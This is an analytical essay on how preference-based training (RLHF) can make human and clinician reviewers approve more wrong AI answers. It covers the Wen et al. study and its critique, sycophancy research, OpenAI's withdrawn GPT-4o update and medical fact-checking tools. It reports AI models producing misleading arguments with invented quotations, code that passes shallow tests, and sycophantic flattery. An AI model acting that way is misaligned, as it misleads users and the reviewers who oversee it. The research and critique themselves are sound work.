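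Suppose a model answers clinical questions correctly 30% of the time. Half of its answers sound assertive and half sound hedged, and both kinds are right equally often. Raters cannot tell right from wrong, but an assertive answer earns one extra point. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-point lead means that raters choose the assertive answer 73% of the time. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the weight of each assertive answer by e², or about 7.39:

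0.5 × 7.39 / (0.5 × 7.39 + 0.5) ≈ 88%

Training on a 73% preference for assertive answers produced a model that is assertive 88% of the time. The model is still right 30% of the time, because sounding assertive raised approval equally for right and wrong answers.

Suppose reviewers accept 40% of hedged wrong answers and 70% of assertive ones. Before training, half the wrong answers are assertive, so the false approval rate is 55%. After training, 88% are assertive, and the rate rises to about 66% (0.88 × 70% + 0.12 × 40%). A smaller β allows the model to drift further, which makes the increase larger.

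| β | Assertive answers | False approval rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 55% | 30% |
| 2 | 62% | 59% | 30% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 66% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 69% | 30% |

Correctness stays the same in this example only because it is assumed to be independent of tone. If assertive answers were right 20% of the time and hedged ones 40%, the same training (β = 0.5) would lower correctness from 30% to about 22%. If the two figures were reversed, because the model was assertive more often when it was right, correctness would rise to about 38%. Rewarding confidence therefore lowers correctness only when confident answers are less likely to be right than hedged ones.

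*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this. Training makes a behaviour more common if it appears more often in the original model's high-scoring answers than in its other answers, with the highest scores counting most. How common the behaviour becomes also depends on how common it was before training. If 1% of the original answers had been assertive, the same one-point reward would have raised the share to only 7%.

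These results describe ideal training. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and that real training only approximates the formula.

### When raters catch some errors and miss others

Clinicians catch some errors, so a second invented example is closer to their situation. Out of 100 answers, 50 are right, 30 contain an obvious error and 20 contain a hidden one. Raters take two points off for an obvious error but score answers with hidden errors as if they were right. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the weight of the obviously wrong answers by e⁻⁴, or about 0.02, which nearly eliminates them.

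| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 71% |
| Wrong, obvious error | 30% | 1% |
| Wrong, hidden error | 20% | 28% |

If reviewers accept 10% of the obviously wrong answers and 70% of those with hidden errors, the false approval rate doubles from 34% to 68%, even though no individual answer has become more persuasive. The rate rises because training has removed the errors that reviewers were good at catching, so most of the remaining wrong answers contain errors they usually miss.

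The model has also become much more accurate, yet the share of all answers that are wrong but approved by reviewers has risen slightly, from 17 to 20 in every 100. A rise in the false approval rate therefore does not prove that a model has learned to persuade, and human review may not be safer even when the model is more accurate.

### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured false approval before and after training on two tasks with known answers. In the reading comprehension task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The questions came from the QuALITY dataset, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. In the programming task, the model solved problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct only if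 it passed every official test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

Wen and colleagues started with small open models, Meta's Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, and ran three separate trainings with different rewards:

- For the first reading model, the reward model had learned from people's verdicts on whether answers and arguments were right. Those people had worked without a time limit.
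- For the second, it had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers to their own requests.
- For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so a program earned its reward by passing the two easiest official tests.

The programming reward imitates what evaluators did in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

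New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

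| Training reward | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after | Mistaken verdicts, before | Mistaken verdicts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on correctness | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Overall approval of the three models rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that all three were getting better.

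The share of mistaken verdicts rose in both reading experiments, and in the first it ended up at more than half. Greater leniency alone would not explain the rise. About half of the reading answers were right, so an evaluator who approved right and wrong answers alike a little more often would have gained about as many correct verdicts as they lost.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether the evaluators had tried less hard. The evaluators used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, so a few gullible people cannot explain the rise in average error.

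The evaluators had three minutes, and the average passage would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so they could check only the parts they found quickly. The result applies to hurried readers. Wen and colleagues did not test the effect of giving the evaluators more time.

The trained models' wrong outputs looked more convincing. In one reading answer, the model supported a wrong choice with invented quotations full of economic figures, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. In one programming example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but 26.8% of the official ones. It was also harder to read, so the evaluator had to rely more on those few tests.

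Part of the rise may still come from selection, as in the second invented case. Wen and colleagues calculated false approval only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in problem difficulty cannot explain the rise. But the errors could differ after training. The trained programming model made fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

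They also ran a control that rewarded only correctness. The reading model was rewarded for choosing the right answer, and the programming model for passing every official test. Evaluators judged 160 of the original 250 problems for each task. Correctness improved, and false approval rose much less than in the main experiments. In reading, evaluators often said they were unsure, since this training had not rewarded good arguments. In programming, their confidence became a better predictor of whether a program worked.

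The control is good evidence that whether reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing depends on the reward. It cannot show that ordinary human weaknesses caused the effect, because the rewards in the main reading experiments had another defect.

### The alleged bugs and the failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on the experiment but found problems in its code. They published their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in the blog-post track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper a year earlier.

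Their first objection is that neither reading reward model was given the passage, which would have settled the answer. Each received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had almost no information about whether the argument was correct.

The second objection is that the model saw only the beginning of each passage during training. The code cut passages off at 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the answer, it rated 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. The model therefore usually had to guess, and training could mainly improve its argument for the answer it chose.

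Their own retrained models also chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, which means the models had not learned much about reading. The starting model supplied with the original code already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

In the programming task, the code cut off the descriptions of 30% to 35% of the problems and limited the model's output to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the output limit may have encouraged dense programs. If so, the limit could explain some of the poor readability that Wen and colleagues attributed to the reward.

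Chandna and colleagues corrected and reran one of the three experiments, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They first used the original code and reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and used new prompts that instructed the model to reason before answering. The prompts also said that a checker would verify the model's quotations, a safeguard that the original evaluators did not have.

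| Version of the reading experiment | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 52% | about 50% |
| Corrected | 49% | 72% |

In the corrected version, the reward and accuracy rose together. Chandna and colleagues conclude that the original experiment provides little evidence of how often standard RLHF produces misleading models. But they "are not questioning the general claim" that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. They say this is clearly true in theory and has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users, as distinct from the judgements of paid annotators.

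Chandna and colleagues' results don't fully support their explanation, either. They write that the missing passages entirely account for the falling accuracy in the simulation. In a third run, however, they again withheld the passages from the reward model and shortened them for the trained model, but kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result is fragile, since the newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove that pattern. The researchers did not test which one was responsible, and mention a tight computing budget.

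Chandna and colleagues also defined failure more narrowly than Wen and colleagues did. They looked for reward rising while accuracy fell, whereas the original claim was that approval rises without a matching gain in accuracy. If the reward rose at all in their third run, a model whose accuracy stayed near chance would still fit the original claim.

Most importantly, the rerun had no human evaluators, so we know that the corrected model gave fewer wrong answers but not whether people would find the remaining ones easier or harder to catch. In the second invented case, accuracy rose by almost the same amount (from 50% to 71%) while false approval doubled.

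If training makes a model more accurate, evaluators could approve fewer wrong answers in total even if they approve a larger share of the wrong answers they see. Suppose the false approval rate in the corrected experiment had risen as it did in the original, from 46.7% to 70.2%. With 51 wrong answers in 100 before training and 28 after, evaluators would have approved about 24 wrong answers before training and 20 after.

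### The reply, and what survives

The original researchers replied in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. They say the flaws in the rewards were deliberate, and they describe the design as a "model organism", an artificial case built for studying a problem. They did not instruct the models to deceive anyone or reward deception directly, so they still regard the effect on human evaluators as unintended.

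They defend the missing passage as a way to simulate people who don't have time to check a long reference text. They also argue that widely used training software often shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may still face the problem.

The first defence is partly convincing. People often judge a text without reading its source, and a reward model without access to the source is one way to represent them. But it is a harsh simulation of the evaluators in the experiment, who had the passage on screen for three minutes. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier study, which supplied the verdicts, had aids such as a tool that verified quotations.

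Shortening the passages for the model in training is harder to defend. It does not represent any weakness in human judgement, and it prevents the model from learning to earn approval honestly. The researchers may have done it because they had limited computing power, but the original paper describes the method as a standard RLHF pipeline, and few readers would expect the model in such a pipeline to be unable to see most of the text it is answering questions about.

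Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper never mentions these choices. This is slightly too strong, because an appendix table lists the reward models' inputs and the passage is not among them. But the table doesn't mention shortened passages, and the main text doesn't discuss either choice.

Nobody has shown that the evaluators' verdicts were wrongly recorded or analysed, so these evaluators did accept more wrong answers from these particular trained models. The control still supports the view that the reward was responsible. But the evidence no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF produces effects of this size, at least for reading.

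The programming result is more reliable, since most of the problem descriptions were complete. In the forum version, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the programming effect. However, the model in that experiment was trained to pass two easy tests, not on human judgements, and people who mostly write easy tests then evaluated it. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that training against a shallow check can produce work that passes other shallow checks of the same kind.

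The reading experiment may be most useful to medicine as an example of what to avoid. A clinician who votes on a discharge summary without opening the chart has roughly the same information as the experiment's reward models. If a developer trains on such votes and gives the model only part of the patient's notes, the medical system will have both of the experiment's faults.

### Agreeing with the user

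Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong, is an older and better-documented example of approval departing from accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined what makes people prefer one answer to another. According to Shapira and colleagues, it found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Wen and colleagues report that Sharma's tests with human readers used a model explicitly instructed to deceive those readers. The tests are therefore evidence that sycophantic text can fool people, but not that training alone would make a model try to deceive them.

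Shapira and colleagues examined several publicly available reward models, which are the step between human preferences and the trained model. They took general-knowledge questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and compared the average rewards of the two sets.

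The reward models scored correction higher than agreement on most questions, but they scored agreement higher on roughly 30% to 40%. A developer therefore could not rely on them to train a model to correct mistaken users.

In a second test, a model wrote several answers to each question and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward had favoured agreement and decreased on the others. This result partly follows from the method, since choosing high-reward answers should select whatever the reward favours. But the researchers had measured the rewards on a different model's answers, so the test shows that the pattern carried over from one model's answers to another's. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

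Their theory explains why a majority preference for agreement need not make a model sycophantic. When training is gentle, what matters is the average of the log-odds, where the log-odds of a preference are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, because that correction warns of an obvious danger. The average is

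0.9 × ln(0.60 / 0.40) + 0.1 × ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ −0.09

Raters prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the learned reward is slightly higher for correction. A few errors that nearly every rater rejects can outweigh many mild preferences for a pleasant answer. This is encouraging for medicine if clinicians reliably reject dangerous advice, but it doesn't protect against dangers they don't notice.

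Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing a behaviour. In the first invented case, the penalty would take one point off every assertive answer, cancelling the raters' bonus. To apply such a penalty, a developer needs a reliable way to detect the unwanted behaviour, and a model in training may find ways around an imperfect detector. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite other researchers who reduced sycophancy with a similar one.

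### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The release was complete on 25 April, and by 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

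OpenAI had made several changes at once, involving users' feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the users' feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

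A new reward can do this even if it is not bad in itself. OpenAI has not published how it weighted its reward signals, but suppose the main signal takes half a point off a sycophantic answer, while users' feedback adds one point. If half of the original answers are sycophantic and β is 0.5, training on the main signal alone would reduce their share to 27%. If the developer instead gives the two signals equal weight, a sycophantic answer receives an average of +0.25 points, and the share rises to 62%.

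How OpenAI approved the update is as relevant here as how it trained the model. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and the release checks included no specific test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' preferences were a poor check on the model because they had already helped to shape it.

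The episode provides evidence from a commercial system, which neither the reading experiment nor its rerun can offer. It also fits the distinction that Chandna and colleagues draw between users' feedback and annotators' judgements. But the only detailed account comes from OpenAI, which changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that separated their effects. OpenAI also did not measure how many wrong answers users approved, and a model can be too flattering without making more factual errors.

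### Training on clinicians' preferences

No published study seems to have measured whether training on clinicians' preferences makes clinicians approve more wrong answers, so the link between RLHF and false approval in medicine is an inference from theory, other tasks and studies of how clinicians read. Developers have begun to use such preference data. For instance, the MOOVE evaluations helped to align a model in the Meditron family. To test for the effect, a study would have to count how many wrong answers clinicians accept from the model before and after training, because comparing accuracy or preference alone would not reveal it.

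On MedArena, an answer with one standard deviation more bold type won about 65% of comparisons when everything else was equal. If a model used that much extra bold type in half of its answers, ideal training on this preference with β at 0.5 would raise that share to about 78%. The same calculation for length, where the estimated preference was 53%, gives a share of only 56%.

More bold type would increase false approval only if it made clinicians less likely to notice errors, which MedArena did not test. The size of the shift depends heavily on β, whose value here is invented.

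The MOOVE data suggest that training on clinicians' votes could improve accuracy as clinicians perceive it, since their votes rarely went against their own accuracy grades. A reward model trained on those votes should learn to penalise the errors clinicians see. The errors they miss would make up a growing share of the remaining errors, as in the second invented case. That share could be substantial, since physicians missed many of the errors planted in the draft replies to patients.

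Clinicians could also train a model to share their misconceptions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the questions also judge the answers, because a person with a mistaken belief may prefer the answer that repeats it. They have not tested this, but clinicians on MedArena do vote on answers to their own questions. A cardiologist with an outdated view of a drug may write a question that reflects it and then prefer the answer that agrees. If another clinician judged the answers, the mistake would influence the vote only if that clinician shared it.

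The effect is likely to be smaller in medicine than in the reading experiment. Clinicians can check a text against what they already know, whereas the reward models in the reading experiment had little to go on besides the argument itself. Developers of medical models can also combine votes with rewards for correct answers to exam questions. But the GPT-4o episode showed that a good reward signal protects a model only while it carries enough weight in training.

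In a direct test, researchers would train one copy of a model on clinicians' votes and another on checked accuracy, and give a third no further training. An independent panel would identify the errors in a set of the copies' answers, and clinicians would then review that set without knowing which copy wrote each answer. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false approval from 55% to 66%, as in the first invented case, the researchers would need about 310 independent reviews of wrong answers per copy. The study of draft replies had 80 reviews of wrong answers, all covering the same four errors.

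## Tested ways to make human review follow accuracy

Analysts can correct votes after clinicians cast them, as in MOOVE's adjusted ranking and MedArena's control for style. Developers can reward correctness directly where a computer can check it. Researchers have also changed the review itself by asking reviewers narrower questions, having them check single claims against a record, and giving them software that points out likely errors. They have tested only some of these remedies with clinicians.

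### Narrower questions

Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, tested how much a preference depends on the question asked. Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model, and Med42-v2-70B, a model specialised for medicine, each wrote a discharge summary for each of 200 hospital admissions. A language model, not a clinician, then compared the two summaries on several questions without being told which model had written each one.

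| Question to the judge | Llama preferred | Med42 preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer supported omissions | 48 | 98 | 54 |
| Fewer supported additions | 159 | 21 | 20 |
| Better clinical quality overall | 77 | 86 | 37 |

A supported omission is a fact that appears in both the patient's notes and the physician's summary but not in the model's. A supported addition is a fact in the model's summary that the notes confirm but the physician left out. In 102 (75.6%) of the 135 admissions where the judge picked a winner on both questions, it picked a different winner for each.

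Much of this reversal is due to length. Med42's summaries contained about 60 facts each and Llama's about 52, and a summary with more facts tends to omit less and add more. Even if the judge's two answers had been unrelated, it would have reversed itself in roughly 63% of admissions, given how often each model won on each question. A supported addition is not an error, so the second question favors brevity rather than accuracy. Dua and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and do not use it as clinical validation.

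In the last row, the two models were almost level on overall quality, although one won by 159 to 21 on a narrower question. An overall vote can hide large differences that offset each other.

Clinicians have also answered separate questions about accuracy, but this has helped less. On MOOVE, a halo effect may have kept their accuracy grades in line with their votes. In the Beijing study of consent forms, a separate search for errors was more informative than the separate score for fidelity.

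### Claims checked one at a time

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest such search in *VeriFact*. For each of 100 patients, they took one hospital-course narrative written by a physician and one written by a model, then split the narratives into a total of 13,290 statements. Three clinicians compared each statement with the patient's earlier notes and labelled it supported, not supported or not addressed.

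The labelling took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. At that pace, one clinician would need about 73 minutes to label a summary with 30 claims.

Clinicians often disagreed about errors even with the record open. They agreed on 88.5% of the short claims from the model's summaries, but on only 34.0% of those that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported". When two of three clinicians agree on a claim, one of the three pairs matches, which gives 33% agreement. The 34.0% figure is so close to this that all three must rarely have called a claim unsupported.

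Chung and colleagues settled most disagreements by majority vote and called in more physicians only for the 478 statements on which all three clinicians had chosen different labels. A majority vote removes careless labels, but it also overrules a lone reader who has found a real error. Suppose each of three clinicians independently catches a given error one time in three, about the rate in the study of draft replies to patients. A majority will catch it 26% of the time, less often than one clinician working alone. At least one of the three will catch it 70% of the time. Merging the readers' lists of errors, as in the UCSF discharge study, therefore works better for errors that are hard to find.

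As in the UCSF study, a claim without support in the record may still be true. Dua and colleagues found support in the earlier notes for only 18.8% of the facts in physicians' discharge summaries, compared with about 65% in the models' summaries. Their data, like Chung and colleagues', came from MIMIC-III, which lacks many ward and clinic notes. A reviewer who counted every unsupported claim as an error would rank the physicians far below the models, mostly because the physicians knew things that aren't in the database.

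### Failure rates and the standard behind them

An average score can be good even when a minority of texts fail badly, so some researchers report the share of texts with at least one error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and obtained 565 notes. Language models flagged thousands of possible errors. Two models from different families then tried to refute each of the 5,898 more important ones, and a third broke ties. After this check, 618 errors remained, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of them.

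That rate depends heavily on the instructions. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction, from strict to lenient, the share of candidate errors that the reviewing model upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes contained an error, depending on the standard. The second model family had far less effect, adding one percentage point to the stricter model's count.

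Clinicians checked samples of the panel's results without knowing what the models had decided. A physician co-author confirmed 20 of 21 errors the panel had kept, and a clinician outside the study confirmed all 12 they saw. But the co-author also judged all nine rejected candidates they checked to be real errors, so the strict panel threw out some errors that a physician would have counted.

A failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing the standard used to judge the notes. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. The automated reviewer may have been too strict, the clinicians may have missed errors, or both.

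### How a record checker handles a wrong dose

Checking every claim by hand takes too long for routine use, so Chung and colleagues built VeriFact to automate it. Suppose a discharge letter contains the sentence "Started carvedilol 50 mg twice daily for high blood pressure", but the dose in the hospital chart is 25 mg. VeriFact would process the sentence in four steps.

1. A language model splits the letter into short claims. Here they are that the patient started carvedilol, that the carvedilol dose is 50 mg, that the patient takes it twice a day, and that the reason is high blood pressure. The model has already split the patient's earlier notes in the same way.
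2. For each claim, a search program retrieves the most relevant facts from those notes, up to 50 in the best versions. For the dose, it finds a physician's order for 25 mg and nursing entries that record 25 mg.
3. The language model compares each claim with the retrieved facts and gives it one of the three labels. It marks the dose "not supported" and the other claims "supported".
4. The reviewer sees the conflict, with a short explanation that the notes record 25 mg.

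The reviewer now has one number to check instead of a whole chart. In one case from the study, VeriFact flagged a claim that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. According to the notes, they had intubated the patient for a procedure. This is the same kind of error as the invented reason for the metformin increase in the English study.

The check can fail at each step. If the patient used to take 50 mg at home and the search returns only an old clinic note, the model will mark the wrong dose as supported. Retrieving more facts lowers this risk, and agreement with clinicians rose with the number of facts. But VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, so it can mark an error as supported when an entry is outdated or mistaken. If the letter leaves out carvedilol, VeriFact will miss the omission because there is no claim to check.

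A checker can also share the writer's mistakes. Chung and colleagues used the same Llama model to write the summaries, split them into claims and judge those claims. If the model misreads an abbreviation when writing, it may misread it again when checking. The final release of their data, described in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), adds judges from other model families, such as Gemma and Qwen. Using a judge from a different family makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

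Some systems correct claims without a human reviewer. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes one that rewrites any claim it classifies as false, for up to three rounds. If it misclassifies a correct dose as false, it can replace that dose before a clinician sees the text.

### What automated checkers catch

VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' final labels on up to 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of short claims in model-written summaries. Two clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims, so Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician.

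This comparison favours the software, because VeriFact had to match a consensus while each clinician had to match another fallible clinician. With two possible labels and independent mistakes, two people who are each right 92% of the time agree about 85% of the time:

0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 0.85

By the same reasoning, 88.5% agreement on short claims implies that each clinician was right about 94% of the time, higher than VeriFact's 88.8%. The estimate is rough, but the data don't establish that the software is more accurate than clinicians. A checker can also reach high agreement without detecting errors. In the example Chung and colleagues print, VeriFact marked 27 of 30 claims as supported, so a checker that approved everything would have matched 90% of those labels.

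Some automated judges are built to reproduce clinicians' scores instead of checking claims. *Artificial Authority* describes one that agreed closely with clinicians on a nine-part quality scale and took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. A judge that reproduces clinicians' ratings well will also score a summary too highly when clinicians miss its errors.

Software is worse at detecting omissions than false statements. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their census, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of consultation notes, each with one intact note and one containing a single planted error. They tested how often a model gave the flawed note a lower score, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. Across eight judge setups, the model did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact,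 but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

Having the model first list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note helped, but rewording the question did not. One version of this method detected 24.6% of notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. A single-prompt version, which was cheaper to run, detected 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

Suppose 15 of 100 notes contain an omission, close to the share in the census, and the false-alarm rates apply to the other 85. The cheaper version would flag about 11 notes, five or six of which would contain an omission, and would miss the other nine or ten notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues warn that the thresholds from their benchmark did not carry over to real scribes' notes, so actual results will differ. They also report that the physicians in Biro's planted-error study caught omissions about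 as often as other errors. Missing omissions may be a weakness specific to models, in which case a clinician and a model checker would complement each other.

### Clinicians who review with flags

A good checker helps only if clinicians act on what it finds. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CARE* with three clinicians, all co-authors, who each reviewed 25 model-written summaries alongside the source documents. In about half the reviews, chosen at random, they saw flags on summary sentences that might be unsupported and on source sentences the summary might have left out. The clinicians highlighted missing information and edited the summary.

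| Measure | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions the clinician highlighted or the software flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The clinicians' own detection of omissions rose by 9.9 points, which chance could explain (p = 0.08). Bedi and colleagues emphasise a larger rise, from 50.4% to 79.0%, but that measure counts an omission as detected whenever the software flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag.

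Their final summaries did not differ measurably. By an automated count, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without flags. Flags for unsupported sentences had no clear effect either. Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of hallucinated sentences when they had flags and 47% when they did not, but with flags on screen they changed flagged hallucinations no more often than unflagged ones.

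False alarms may be part of the reason. Each review showed about 25 omission flags, but only four or five of them (17.7%) marked a real omission. For the clinicians' own highlights, the figure was 15.2%. GPT-5 was used to determine which omissions were real, so some of these false alarms may be disagreements about what matters. Bedi and colleagues also acknowledge that the answer key and the checker come from the same model family and may share mistakes.

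In a printed example, produced with later settings, the software flagged six sentences in a 33-sentence summary that had two unsupported ones. One false alarm was the correct sentence "Add Carvedilol 25mg twice daily to help with blood pressure control." The software had found the same dose fully supported elsewhere in the summary. The flag may have been for the stated purpose, but a reviewer can't tell that from a flag on the whole sentence. Splitting the sentence into claims, as VeriFact does, would separate the dose from the purpose.

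For long hospital records, CARE had to flag more than 60% of the source sentences to reach its target for missed omissions. Clinicians still have to read most of the record, so they save little effort.

Other studies have measured whether clinicians like such tools. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, clinicians could click on a summary sentence to see its source, and found this intuitive. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, 87.5% of the physicians said the summaries would make them faster, but the study found no significant time savings. Some physicians ignored the summaries after noticing what they took to be small inaccuracies. Clinicians' opinion of a review aid can differ from its measured effect, just as their opinion of a text can differ from its accuracy.

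### Critique and debate

A model can also critique a text instead of marking it. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues studied models that critique their own output. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that they found larger models were better critics but also produced text that was harder to criticise. It isn't obvious which effect grows faster with model size. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained a model to write critiques that point out bugs in code.

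Khan and colleagues (2024), among others, found that debate between two models helped judges more than consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. But *Confirmation bias* points out that the consultant in those tests argued for the correct answer only half the time. A current model is usually right more often than that, which makes it harder for debate to beat. In the paper's own two studies, people who received structured help did no better overall than people who just talked to a capable model.

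Later debate experiments have been more encouraging, though their settings differ:

- *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that, with debate, human judges were right about 70.1% of disputed factual claims. Model judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds reached 78.5%.
- In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about ten scientific and technical discoveries raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but that smaller rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, had a p-value of 1.0 and so is no evidence of a benefit. Results for weaker model judges ranged from improvement to decline.

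None of these experiments was designed to test clinicians who review medical text. Debate also works better for a question with two clear answers than for a discharge letter with dozens of claims. Debate can expose the wrong carvedilol dose only if one of the models mentions it, and two models that tend to miss the same errors may both overlook it.

### Which remedy closes which gap

The remedies differ in which of the three kinds of dissociation they address.

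| Remedy | Reader accepts a known error | Other features break a tie | Reader misses the error | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accuracy question | Reveals it | Reveals it | No help | Clinicians on MOOVE, a model judge in Dua and colleagues |
| Claim-by-claim check by people | Reveals it if compared with the vote | Shows which ties are real | Catches some | Clinicians, as annotators |
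| Independent readers who pool errors | Reveals it if compared with the vote | Shows which ties are real | Catches more than one reader | Hospitalists at UCSF |
| Failure rates | No help | Unaffected by tie-breaking | Only as good as the search behind them | Models, with samples checked by clinicians |
| Automated flags | Little help | No help | Catch some, with many false alarms | Three clinicians, all co-authors |
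| Critique and debate | May change the reader's mind | No help | Help only if a model raises the error | People judging non-medical questions, and models |

No single remedy is enough, as shown by the version of the invented contest between models S and L in which L's answers contain 15 hidden errors. A perfect checker would point out all 15, and an accuracy question would remove ties from the count.

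| Method | S wins | L wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall vote | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Overall vote with a perfect checker | 35 | 65 | 0 |
| Accuracy question | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Accuracy question with a perfect checker | 35 | 10 | 55 |

Even if reviewers detect every error, the less accurate model, L, still wins the overall vote, because they choose by length in the remaining 55 ties. Asking reviewers which answer is more accurate puts S ahead but understates its lead. If a checker found only 9 of the 15 hidden errors, L would win the overall vote 71 to 29, and S would win on accuracy 29 to 10.
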